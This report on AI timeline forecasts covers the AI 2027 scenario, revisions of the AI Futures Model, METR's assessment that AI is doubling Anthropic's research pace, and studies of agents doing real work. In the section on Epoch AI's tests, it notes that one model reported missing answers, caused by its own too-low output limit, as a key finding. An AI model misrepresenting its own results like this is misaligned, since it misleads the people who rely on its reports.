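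The title *AI 2027* has misled people about what its writers expected. They chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, but their medians were later. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as AGI forecasts nearly always do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The rest of the team had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. The co-author suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

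The accompanying model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers faster and at low cost. One version started from METR's time horizon at 80% success and projected its growth to the length at which such a coder seemed likely. It gave a good deal of weight to accelerating growth, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before.

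In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticized this curve in detail. Its doubling times add up to a finite number. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon is then infinite, whatever its starting value. An AI that starts at 15 minutes reaches a work month in 28 months, and one that starts at a single second, a horizon 900 times shorter, reaches it in 39. With steady doubling, starting at one second would add 44 months instead of 11. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the assumed 10% and only slightly on the measured starting horizon. Titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's past data badly, and that a graph the team had shown publicly did not match the model's curve.

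Eli Lifland, who had done much of the modelling, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model and its description. He kept the idea of acceleration, for which there is a decent argument. People who can manage a four-year project can usually manage an eight-year one, so an AI as good as they are would have no particular limit on the length of project it could manage. Steady doubling never reaches that point. This supports some curve that eventually bends upwards, but it can't be used to work out when the bend comes or how sharp it is.

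Lifland had never fully trusted the result. In April 2025 the two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be flawed or leave out something important.

### From coding to research judgement

At the end of 2025, the team, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced the separate calculations behind *AI 2027* with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It simulates an AI company's progress in three overlapping stages.

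The first stage is the automation of coding. In the model, AI does more of the programming and researchers can try more ideas as "effective compute" rises, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The stage ends at the Automated Coder milestone, when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

The second stage, which ends with SAR, concerns research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. A researcher with better taste learns more from the same computers. In the model, AI's taste improves by three standard deviations, measured across human researchers, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If taste follows a bell curve, that is the distance from an average researcher to the best one in about 740.

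In the third stage, the AI's improvements feed back into making better AI. Progress keeps accelerating if the AI's capacity for research grows faster than the amount of research each new improvement requires. Suppose a software improvement doubles the amount of research the AI can do in a given time. If the next improvement of that size requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will take less time to find. If it requires three times as much, it will take longer, and progress will slow unless the company adds more computers.

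The second stage matters most for autonomous planning, because an Automated Coder could still get its plans from people.

The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

### How the authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their dates often and in public. Their medians have referred to different events at different times, so the revisions in the table are only roughly comparable.

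| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI in 2027 | |
| April 2025 | Runaway progress in 2028 | AGI in 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI at the end of 2029 | AGI in 2033 |
| November 2025 | | AGI in 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | AGI at the start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder, earlier by a similar amount |
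| August 2026 | SAR by the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

The dates moved later through 2025, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because agents were improving more slowly than *AI 2027* had assumed. They then moved earlier throughout 2026. Kokotajlo's latest estimate is the same year he had been giving since 2022.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's revised tasks and newest results showed the time horizon growing faster than the authors had thought, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

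Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace, from the calculated forecast. He may well have been right, since someone who works with a model learns things that a benchmark misses, but neither figure was based on a measurement.

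By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they preferred, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they subtract 1 and extend the growth of the remainder. Someone still has to estimate the uplift an Automated Coder requires. If that were 17 and uplift were now 2, the remainder would have to grow from 1 to 16, which is four doublings.

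### Scoring AI 2027

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of actual events with the pace in the story. A score of 1 means that a quantity grew exactly as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

In February 2026 they estimated that the measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The figure depends somewhat on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%. Treating each prediction separately, which they considered a worse guide, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With more data in July, they raised the estimate to around 75%.

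The scenario came out in April 2025 and predicts a runaway acceleration of AI research during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 to 51 months, which gives a date between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would take 28 to 44 months, which gives a date between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned in February that such adjusted dates might be too early because computing power and staff would grow more slowly in later years, though they had not yet allowed for AI speeding up the research.

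Authors who grade their own predictions can be generous, especially with qualitative ones. But a forecast that was a third too fast was still much more accurate than the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts, which were far too slow.

### The revision of November 2026

On November 10, 2026 the team published a revision in a hurry, warning that it might contain errors. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. (Two raised to the power of 0.8 is 1.74.)

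In August, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. They calculated that a speed-up this large was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although the measurable quantities had been well behind it in July. These findings can both be true, because the scenario assumed that AI would have to be more capable than it is now before it sped up research this much. METR's estimate may also be too high.

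The authors then forecast SAR in several ways, most of them simple.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained from each point on a general index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
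| A small model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The two dates in the first row depend on whether one allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The two dates in the fourth row depend on whether one believes what staff said about earlier speed-ups or assumes that AI gave no real help until a year ago. Davidson's model gives superintelligence within about a year, but only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more computers.

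All six calculations give 2027 or 2028, but their agreement means less than it seems to, because nearly all of them draw on about a year of evidence from one company, Anthropic. Several also use its employees' impressions of their own productivity. If those impressions are inflated, or if Anthropic had an unusually good year, most of the dates in the table are too early for the same reason.

The last method is the only one that uses the full model. It runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges judged plausible, then discards every run in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than 400 would have reached that speed-up. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September, which helps explain why SAR follows within months. Also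 requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May moved the dates later, because the runs with the fastest growth no longer dominated.

Filtering is a sound way to learn from evidence if at least one of the runs is roughly right. When fewer than 4% pass, there is a fair chance that none is roughly right and that the survivors match one number for the wrong reasons. The filter also treats 1.7 as certain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which corresponds to a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times if AI's share is held at 80%.

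Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model's inputs and structure but reached no strong conclusion. Part of the explanation is probably that, in the December 2025 version, the team lowered its expectations of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, which moved its dates back by years. The November surprise was a large speed-up at that stage. On this point, the earlier model that titotal criticised was apparently closer to the truth than its more careful successor.

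Taking everything into account, all the authors now expect SAR at some point in 2027, rather than specifically in February, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a somewhat easier target about a 20% chance of being met by 2039.

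### Disputes over the inputs

Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a speed-up of 1.7 would be enormous. Progress comes from both more training computation and better software, and AI researchers mostly speed up the software. If each normally contributes half of the growth, doubling the overall pace through software alone requires software progress to be three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if software normally contributes two-thirds.

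Researchers also need computers for their experiments. In a common textbook formula, output grows with the square roots of labour and computing power, so tripling output with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Allowing for other estimates, Cotra put the necessary increase in labour at about four to nine times, then raised it to around ten because easy discoveries also get used up faster. She noted that this was surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI made them about twelve times faster. If such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

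The economist Tadepalli (2026, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*) at first accepted this reasoning, then changed his mind. He considered a sevenfold speed-up, which is enough to produce most of the acceleration in one published model. If output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, making each one seven times faster is worth as much as having 49 times as many. Anthropic should then prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI, and he doubted that anyone there would agree.

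OpenAI had asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The same formula converts that to a speed-up of only 1.3, which would raise the overall pace of progress by 10% to 12%. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.2 is itself a useful assistant and OpenAI is a different company. But a fivefold difference between two ways of asking about the same thing is a serious problem for any model that uses the answer as an input.

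Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic had given its researchers far more computing power for experiments than the old trend would have, since a company has strong reason to do so when its researchers become more productive. If that power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have sped up by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI. He concluded that AI explains much less of the acceleration than METR guessed, though METR saw confidential evidence that he did not.

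Davidson, whose small model is one of the six methods, separated two questions that the headline dates combine: when AI research will be fully automated, and whether that will lead to runaway progress. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he wrote that AI was already much better at research than he had realised, and was improving faster, so full automation was nearer. He changed his view less on the second question. A doubling of the pace rules out the strong claim that researchers can do nothing more without more computers, but a shortage of computers could still slow progress later. This matters much less for autonomous planning than for superintelligence, because AI would already have a strong form of autonomous planning by the time it had automated research.

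Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the revision was in the right direction but put the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also wondered why people had needed METR's report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

The clearest test of how much one input can matter came from a reader, ronbodkin (2026), who rebuilt the model. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin divided research taste into judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at full scale and judging whether the thing being measured is worth having, which ronbodkin calls validity. An AI can practise the first skill because feedback comes fairly soon, but feedback on the second is slow and unreliable, since a system may score well on a test and still be useless.

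If both skills improve by three standard deviations per year of progress, this version puts the arrival of AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything in June 2027, about a month from the original median. If validity instead improves by half a standard deviation per year of progress and nothing else changes, the date is February 2029.

An outsider could make that change in a few days only because the model's workings were public. Nobody can do the same to a panel's median of 2050, which has no parts to replace. The published details also let Titotal show that the old curve hardly depended on its starting point. Sarma and colleagues think influential models of this kind have had too little independent testing, and want it to become routine, as it is for climate models.

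Testing of that kind can show that changing the assumed rate at which validity improves moves the arrival date by 20 months, but it can't establish the actual rate. Nobody has measured how quickly AI is getting better at telling a worthwhile research goal from a misleading one, and both the three and the half are guesses.

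## Studies of AI doing real work

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 2027, largely because of a single study of one company. Studies of AI at work help estimate when machines will plan on their own in two ways. People at work often give an agent a goal and leave it to find a way there, so the studies show how much agents already plan on their own. They also test whether progress on benchmarks carries over to goals that nobody wrote as a test.

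These studies measure different things. An agent can finish half its tasks and still produce work that nobody would publish. AI can also speed up a team while people continue to make all the plans.

### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's records of its own research come closest to measuring autonomous planning, because its researchers set the tasks and agents carry them out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

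Success varied a lot with the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of their checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Writing inference code probably demands more planning, because the code has to fit into a large system and run fast, while watching a training run can take hours but needs few decisions.

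The 46% rests on two estimates. METR times people on most of its tasks, but OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would have taken a person. The success rate is also an estimate, because everyday research rarely comes with a program that can score it. If the grading passed one failure in five and never rejected a success, the recorded rise from 23% to 46% would correspond to a true rise from about 4% to about 33%, so agents would be less capable than recorded but would have improved faster.

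A change in the mix of tasks could also distort the comparison. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may delegate more of those tasks. At October's rates, agents would succeed 52% of the time if half of the tasks were training-run checks and half were inference code, but 30% of the time if a tenth were checks and the rest inference code. Researchers may equally have handed over harder jobs as the agents improved, in which case the doubling since March understates the progress.

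eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that more than half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention. In Feng and colleagues' classification, the researcher's role on those tasks was closer to approver or consultant than to observer. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) adds that people set the research priorities.

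OpenAI's two success rates allow a rough check on METR's time horizon. If the typical task takes three hours and success falls with task length as steeply as it usually does on METR's tasks, the 46% success rate implies a horizon of about two and a half hours at 50% success. That is roughly a sixteenth of the work week that the best models manage on METR's tasks. The 23% rate from March implies a horizon of about 45 minutes. The horizon on OpenAI's own work would then have doubled about every four months, close to the recent pace on METR's tasks.

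So the benchmark seems to be a much better guide to how fast horizons grow in real research than to how long they are, at least at 50% success. When Naam compared the same models on both scales at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times the real ones for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The slower growth he found at 80% may come from impossible tasks, which can keep that horizon short even while agents improve greatly on the other tasks.

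Success rates don't measure whether research as a whole is speeding up. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but eWeek notes that the available computing power had also grown substantially, which makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate. It adds that 3.1 times as much agent running time need not produce 3.1 times as much science. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users. This expense matters when estimating the arrival of HLMI, but not when estimating how soon machines will plan autonomously.

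### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the quality of the results by the standard it expects of employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each task has a rubric, or list of requirements, and a model's score is the share of requirements its output meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

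In the first round, published in October, the two leading models averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so the index would not have predicted this difference in their usefulness to Epoch AI.

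A model with an average score of 82% may still rarely complete a whole task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 in about 2% of its attempts. If that 82% rose to 97%, it would meet all 20 in 54% of attempts. Real failures are not independent, but the arithmetic shows why a model can go from almost never completing a task to completing it regularly while its average score rises only modestly.

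Epoch AI has already removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it removes every task that a model masters, the headline result that "no model reached the standard on any task" will stay true for a long time, whatever the models learn to do.

Most of the failures were errors of judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but drew a graph too cluttered to read easily, while a human designer drew a simple one. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts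 and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That last habit is the most serious for autonomous planning, because an unguided agent has no reason to redo a draft that it rates above a good human one.

Whether an employer can delegate a job to AI depends as much on the standard required as on the model. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at a contractor's level, so an employer satisfied with that level could already delegate that job. Epoch AI's test shows what is wrong with the work in more detail than a success rate could, but it covers only a handful of task types at one small organisation with high standards, so it can't show how common such failures are in other workplaces.

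In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job with AI, but it failed every task. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

### Developers with and without AI

Showing that AI causes people to get more done requires comparing similar work with and without AI. Success rates and grades can't establish this. In the best-known comparison, METR asked 16 experienced developers in the first half of 2025 to complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Surprisingly, the tasks with AI took 19% longer.

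Because the choice was random, the developers could not save the easy tasks for AI, so a trial of this kind can identify a cause. But it measured how much AI helped the developers, not what AI could do on its own. The developers steered the work themselves, mostly in a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Those models could finish hour-long tasks at most about half of the time, and the result is outdated as evidence about the AI agents of late 2026.

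METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February. In the table, a minus sign means that AI saved time.

| Developers | Tasks from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of them who returned | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
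| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed too. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

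A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the effect. For example, if AI saved a developer 5% of the time on eight two-hour tasks and cut two 20-hour tasks to two hours each, it would save 66% of the time over all ten. If the developer kept the two long tasks out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 5%.

The study had other problems. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long the task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which a comparison of times would not measure. METR still thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

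It has considered other designs, including shorter, better-paid experiments and assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by person would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder because half of the volunteers would have to give up AI altogether. People are harder to recruit for work without AI as it becomes more useful, so good causal evidence is scarcest for the newest models.

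The first trial's most lasting result may be how badly the developers judged their own speed. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%, but it had added 19%. Many figures from AI companies depend on the same kind of judgement, including the twelvefold speed-up that some of Anthropic's staff have reported informally. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way its questions were framed.

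Counting output does not rely on people's own impressions, but it can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

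Individual speed is hard to measure, so one alternative is to study what a whole company achieves. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use.

METR published its assessment on November 5. Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. In the year after October 2025, scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

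The figure depends on how one analyses the scores. METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier speed-up figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Considering all the evidence it saw, METR settled on roughly a doubling.

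Outsiders have interpreted the graph in other ways. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change of pace. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that the internal models rule this out. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits well. Some of the internal models are probably earlier or later versions of the same underlying model, so the graph contains less independent evidence than its number of points implies.

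Even a speed-up of 1.63 times is higher than the 1.15 to 1.3 times that, according to Mowshowitz, the careful forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted this year.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish, because METR compared Anthropic before and after a date and had no similar company working without AI as a control. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but its figure of about 80% for AI's share was a guess. It also thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025.

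The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun 2024), offers another explanation, that Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that speedup to AI doing the research, because agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but a similar one appeared in late 2025.

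This would also help explain the 1.4. If other developers had already sped up during the earlier period, including their models would raise the old pace and make the recent acceleration look smaller. METR saw private evidence about the cause that nostalgebraist did not, so the objection doesn't refute METR's guess, but no public evidence rules the objection out. Anthropic's future pace may settle the question. If the cause was a training method that arrived late, the pace should stay at about double the old one, as it apparently did at OpenAI. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from rising over the next year.

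METR's assessment is stronger evidence that AI speeds up research than that AI plans on its own. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. If METR is right about what caused the speedup, a company can roughly double its pace while people still plan the most important work. The benchmark tasks behind the estimate are also well specified, and METR is unsure how far the result extends to broader work.

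### Companies measuring themselves

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is plausible, since an account of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to competitors. But because of the redactions, readers have to take the 80% largely on trust.

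There is some reason to prefer METR's account to Anthropic's. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

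The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically meaningless, but a doubling also counts as dramatic acceleration of progress by AI under Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought after reading the policy and the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had passed the company's early warning threshold.

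It is hard to guess which way a company's own figures are biased, because a company seeking investors gains by looking fast, while one with a safety threshold at two may prefer to stay just under it. OpenAI has published more detail about its agents' failures than Anthropic has, and a company that wanted only to impress would probably not have published a 75% failure rate. But OpenAI still chose the measures, the tasks and the grading method, and nobody outside the company can regrade the attempts.

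An outside evaluator reduces these problems but does not remove them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several that METR disclosed. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that if it criticised a company's redactions, it could lose access to such companies in future.

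## Why the estimates differ by decades

People who follow AI closely know the same benchmarks and company studies, yet their dates are more than twenty years apart. The table lists the main estimates in use at the end of 2026. Erdil (2025) gave one of the later dates in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expecting AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work (every job that people can do from home).

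| Median date | Event | When asked | Who answered | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | SAR | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Nobody deliberately slows development |
| 2028 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | None stated |
| 2030 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | None stated |
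| 2030 | HLMI | Around the start of 2025 | 421 readers of the AI Digest | None stated |
| About 2033 | AGI, by Metaculus' four tests | Early 2026 | Metaculus users | None stated |
| About 2045 | Full automation of remote work | April 2025 | Erdil | None stated |
| 2047 | HLMI | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | No major disruption to science |
| 2047 | AGI | April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AGI arrives before 2100 |
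| 2050 | AGI | April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Two of the conditions substantially affect the estimates. If the panel's experts allowed for the possibility that AGI won't arrive this century, their date would be around 2057. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody slows development, but they urge companies to slow it. If the companies do, SAR will come later for a reason outside the model.

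### How much each cause explains

The same people give much later dates for harder events. The panel's experts put AGI twenty years after day-long software tasks. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060, 10 to 15 years after his date for remote work.

Definitions also matter to people who expect powerful AI soon. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, writes that when the dates are only a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple a median forecast. Her test for the full automation of AI research is that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. A much easier milestone, which she calls adequacy, requires only that the work doesn't stop altogether without people. No major sector of the economy has ever reached even that milestone,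 including farming, which still needs people to operate the tractors.

But definitions don't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Automating all white-collar work is at least as hard as reaching the panel's AGI, apart from the panel's requirements about cost and being on sale. The project's members would therefore probably answer the panel's question with 2028 or soon after, more than twenty years before the panel's date. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away.

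The age of the answers probably explains only a few years of the spread between groups. The researchers gave 2047 before AI agents were very useful. The panel's experts answered in 2026, when agents could work alone for hours, and gave 2050 for an event that doesn't even include physical work. Individuals have changed their estimates more. Erdil's earlier estimate of 40 years pointed to about 2063, but by April 2025 he expected roughly the same event in 2045. The panel answered before OpenAI's system solved Navier–Stokes and before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its dates might be earlier now.

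Who answers the survey matters more. The AI Digest's readers and the AI researchers forecast HLMI under the same definition, a little over a year apart, and their medians differ by 17 years. Self-selection is a more likely explanation than profession. People who expect HLMI soon may be keener to read a newsletter about AI progress and fill in its survey, while the economists, computer scientists and policy researchers on the panel gave similar forecasts. Self-selection does not explain why people hold different views in the first place. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

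The estimates probably differ most because forecasters disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) considers three paths plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. Forecasters who expect acceleration will put the events in the table close together, because an SAR would soon build whatever was still missing. Others will expect each harder event to take additional years of data and experiments, so their estimates depend more on which event they are forecasting.

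Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence covers only AI research. If someone thinks a lack of data from other fields will hold AI back, faster research at Anthropic gives her no reason to change her mind. He also notes that Google DeepMind's public models have largely caught up with its rivals', although he had believed its internal models were weaker. That would be surprising if help from internal models already decided who was ahead.

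The reasons people give may not determine their estimates. Muehlhauser found in 2016 that when he seemed to change someone's mind about part of an argument, such as how to extrapolate from past progress, the person's overall estimate rarely changed.

### Lifland's early date and Erdil's late one

In April 2025, Lifland's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2031, and Erdil's for the automation of remote work was about 2045. According to Epoch AI, a crucial disagreement between them is whether better benchmark scores are good evidence of progress towards HLMI.

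Lifland starts with RE-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning problems that he thought AI had about an even chance of mastering by the end of 2025. Four main gaps would remain: real research projects take longer, give worse feedback and involve much more code, and AI would have to become much cheaper or faster than people at doing them. He estimated how long AI would take to cross these gaps at the 2024 pace, then adjusted for changes in computing power and for AI's growing help with research. He thought it quite plausible that by the end of 2028 AI would make algorithms improve about five times as fast, with AGI perhaps a year or so later.

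AI beat the human expert on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, but its score of 1.13 was well short of the maximum, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.82. Lifland was least sure how long it would take to cross the gaps, and accepted that the data did not rule out a much longer time.

One objection is that AGI may need new concepts, and that AI able only to run experiments wouldn't help much in finding them. The history of belief propagation, a method of reasoning with probabilities, offers evidence for both sides. Judea Pearl proposed it in 1982, and more computing power would not have produced it sooner, since people can do it by hand. But Robert Gallager had published much the same method in 1962 for correcting errors in coded messages, and nobody recognised that the two were the same until the 1990s. An AI that had read papers from both fields might have made the connection much earlier.

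Erdil starts with revenue, because no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work. He estimates that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide from remote work. If Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at its recent average rate, its revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He thinks the growth rate of AI revenue will most plausibly fall by about 30% with each doubling.

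He also doubts that AI can speed up its own development much without more computers and data. He thinks a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work, so AI won't automate it much sooner. And to do all remote work, AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the workers' brains. He puts a brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, so all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched about 4 million brains. In 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of every human brain combined.

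Erdil called his arguments against runaway software progress "not very strong". He gave a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months with little growth in computing power.
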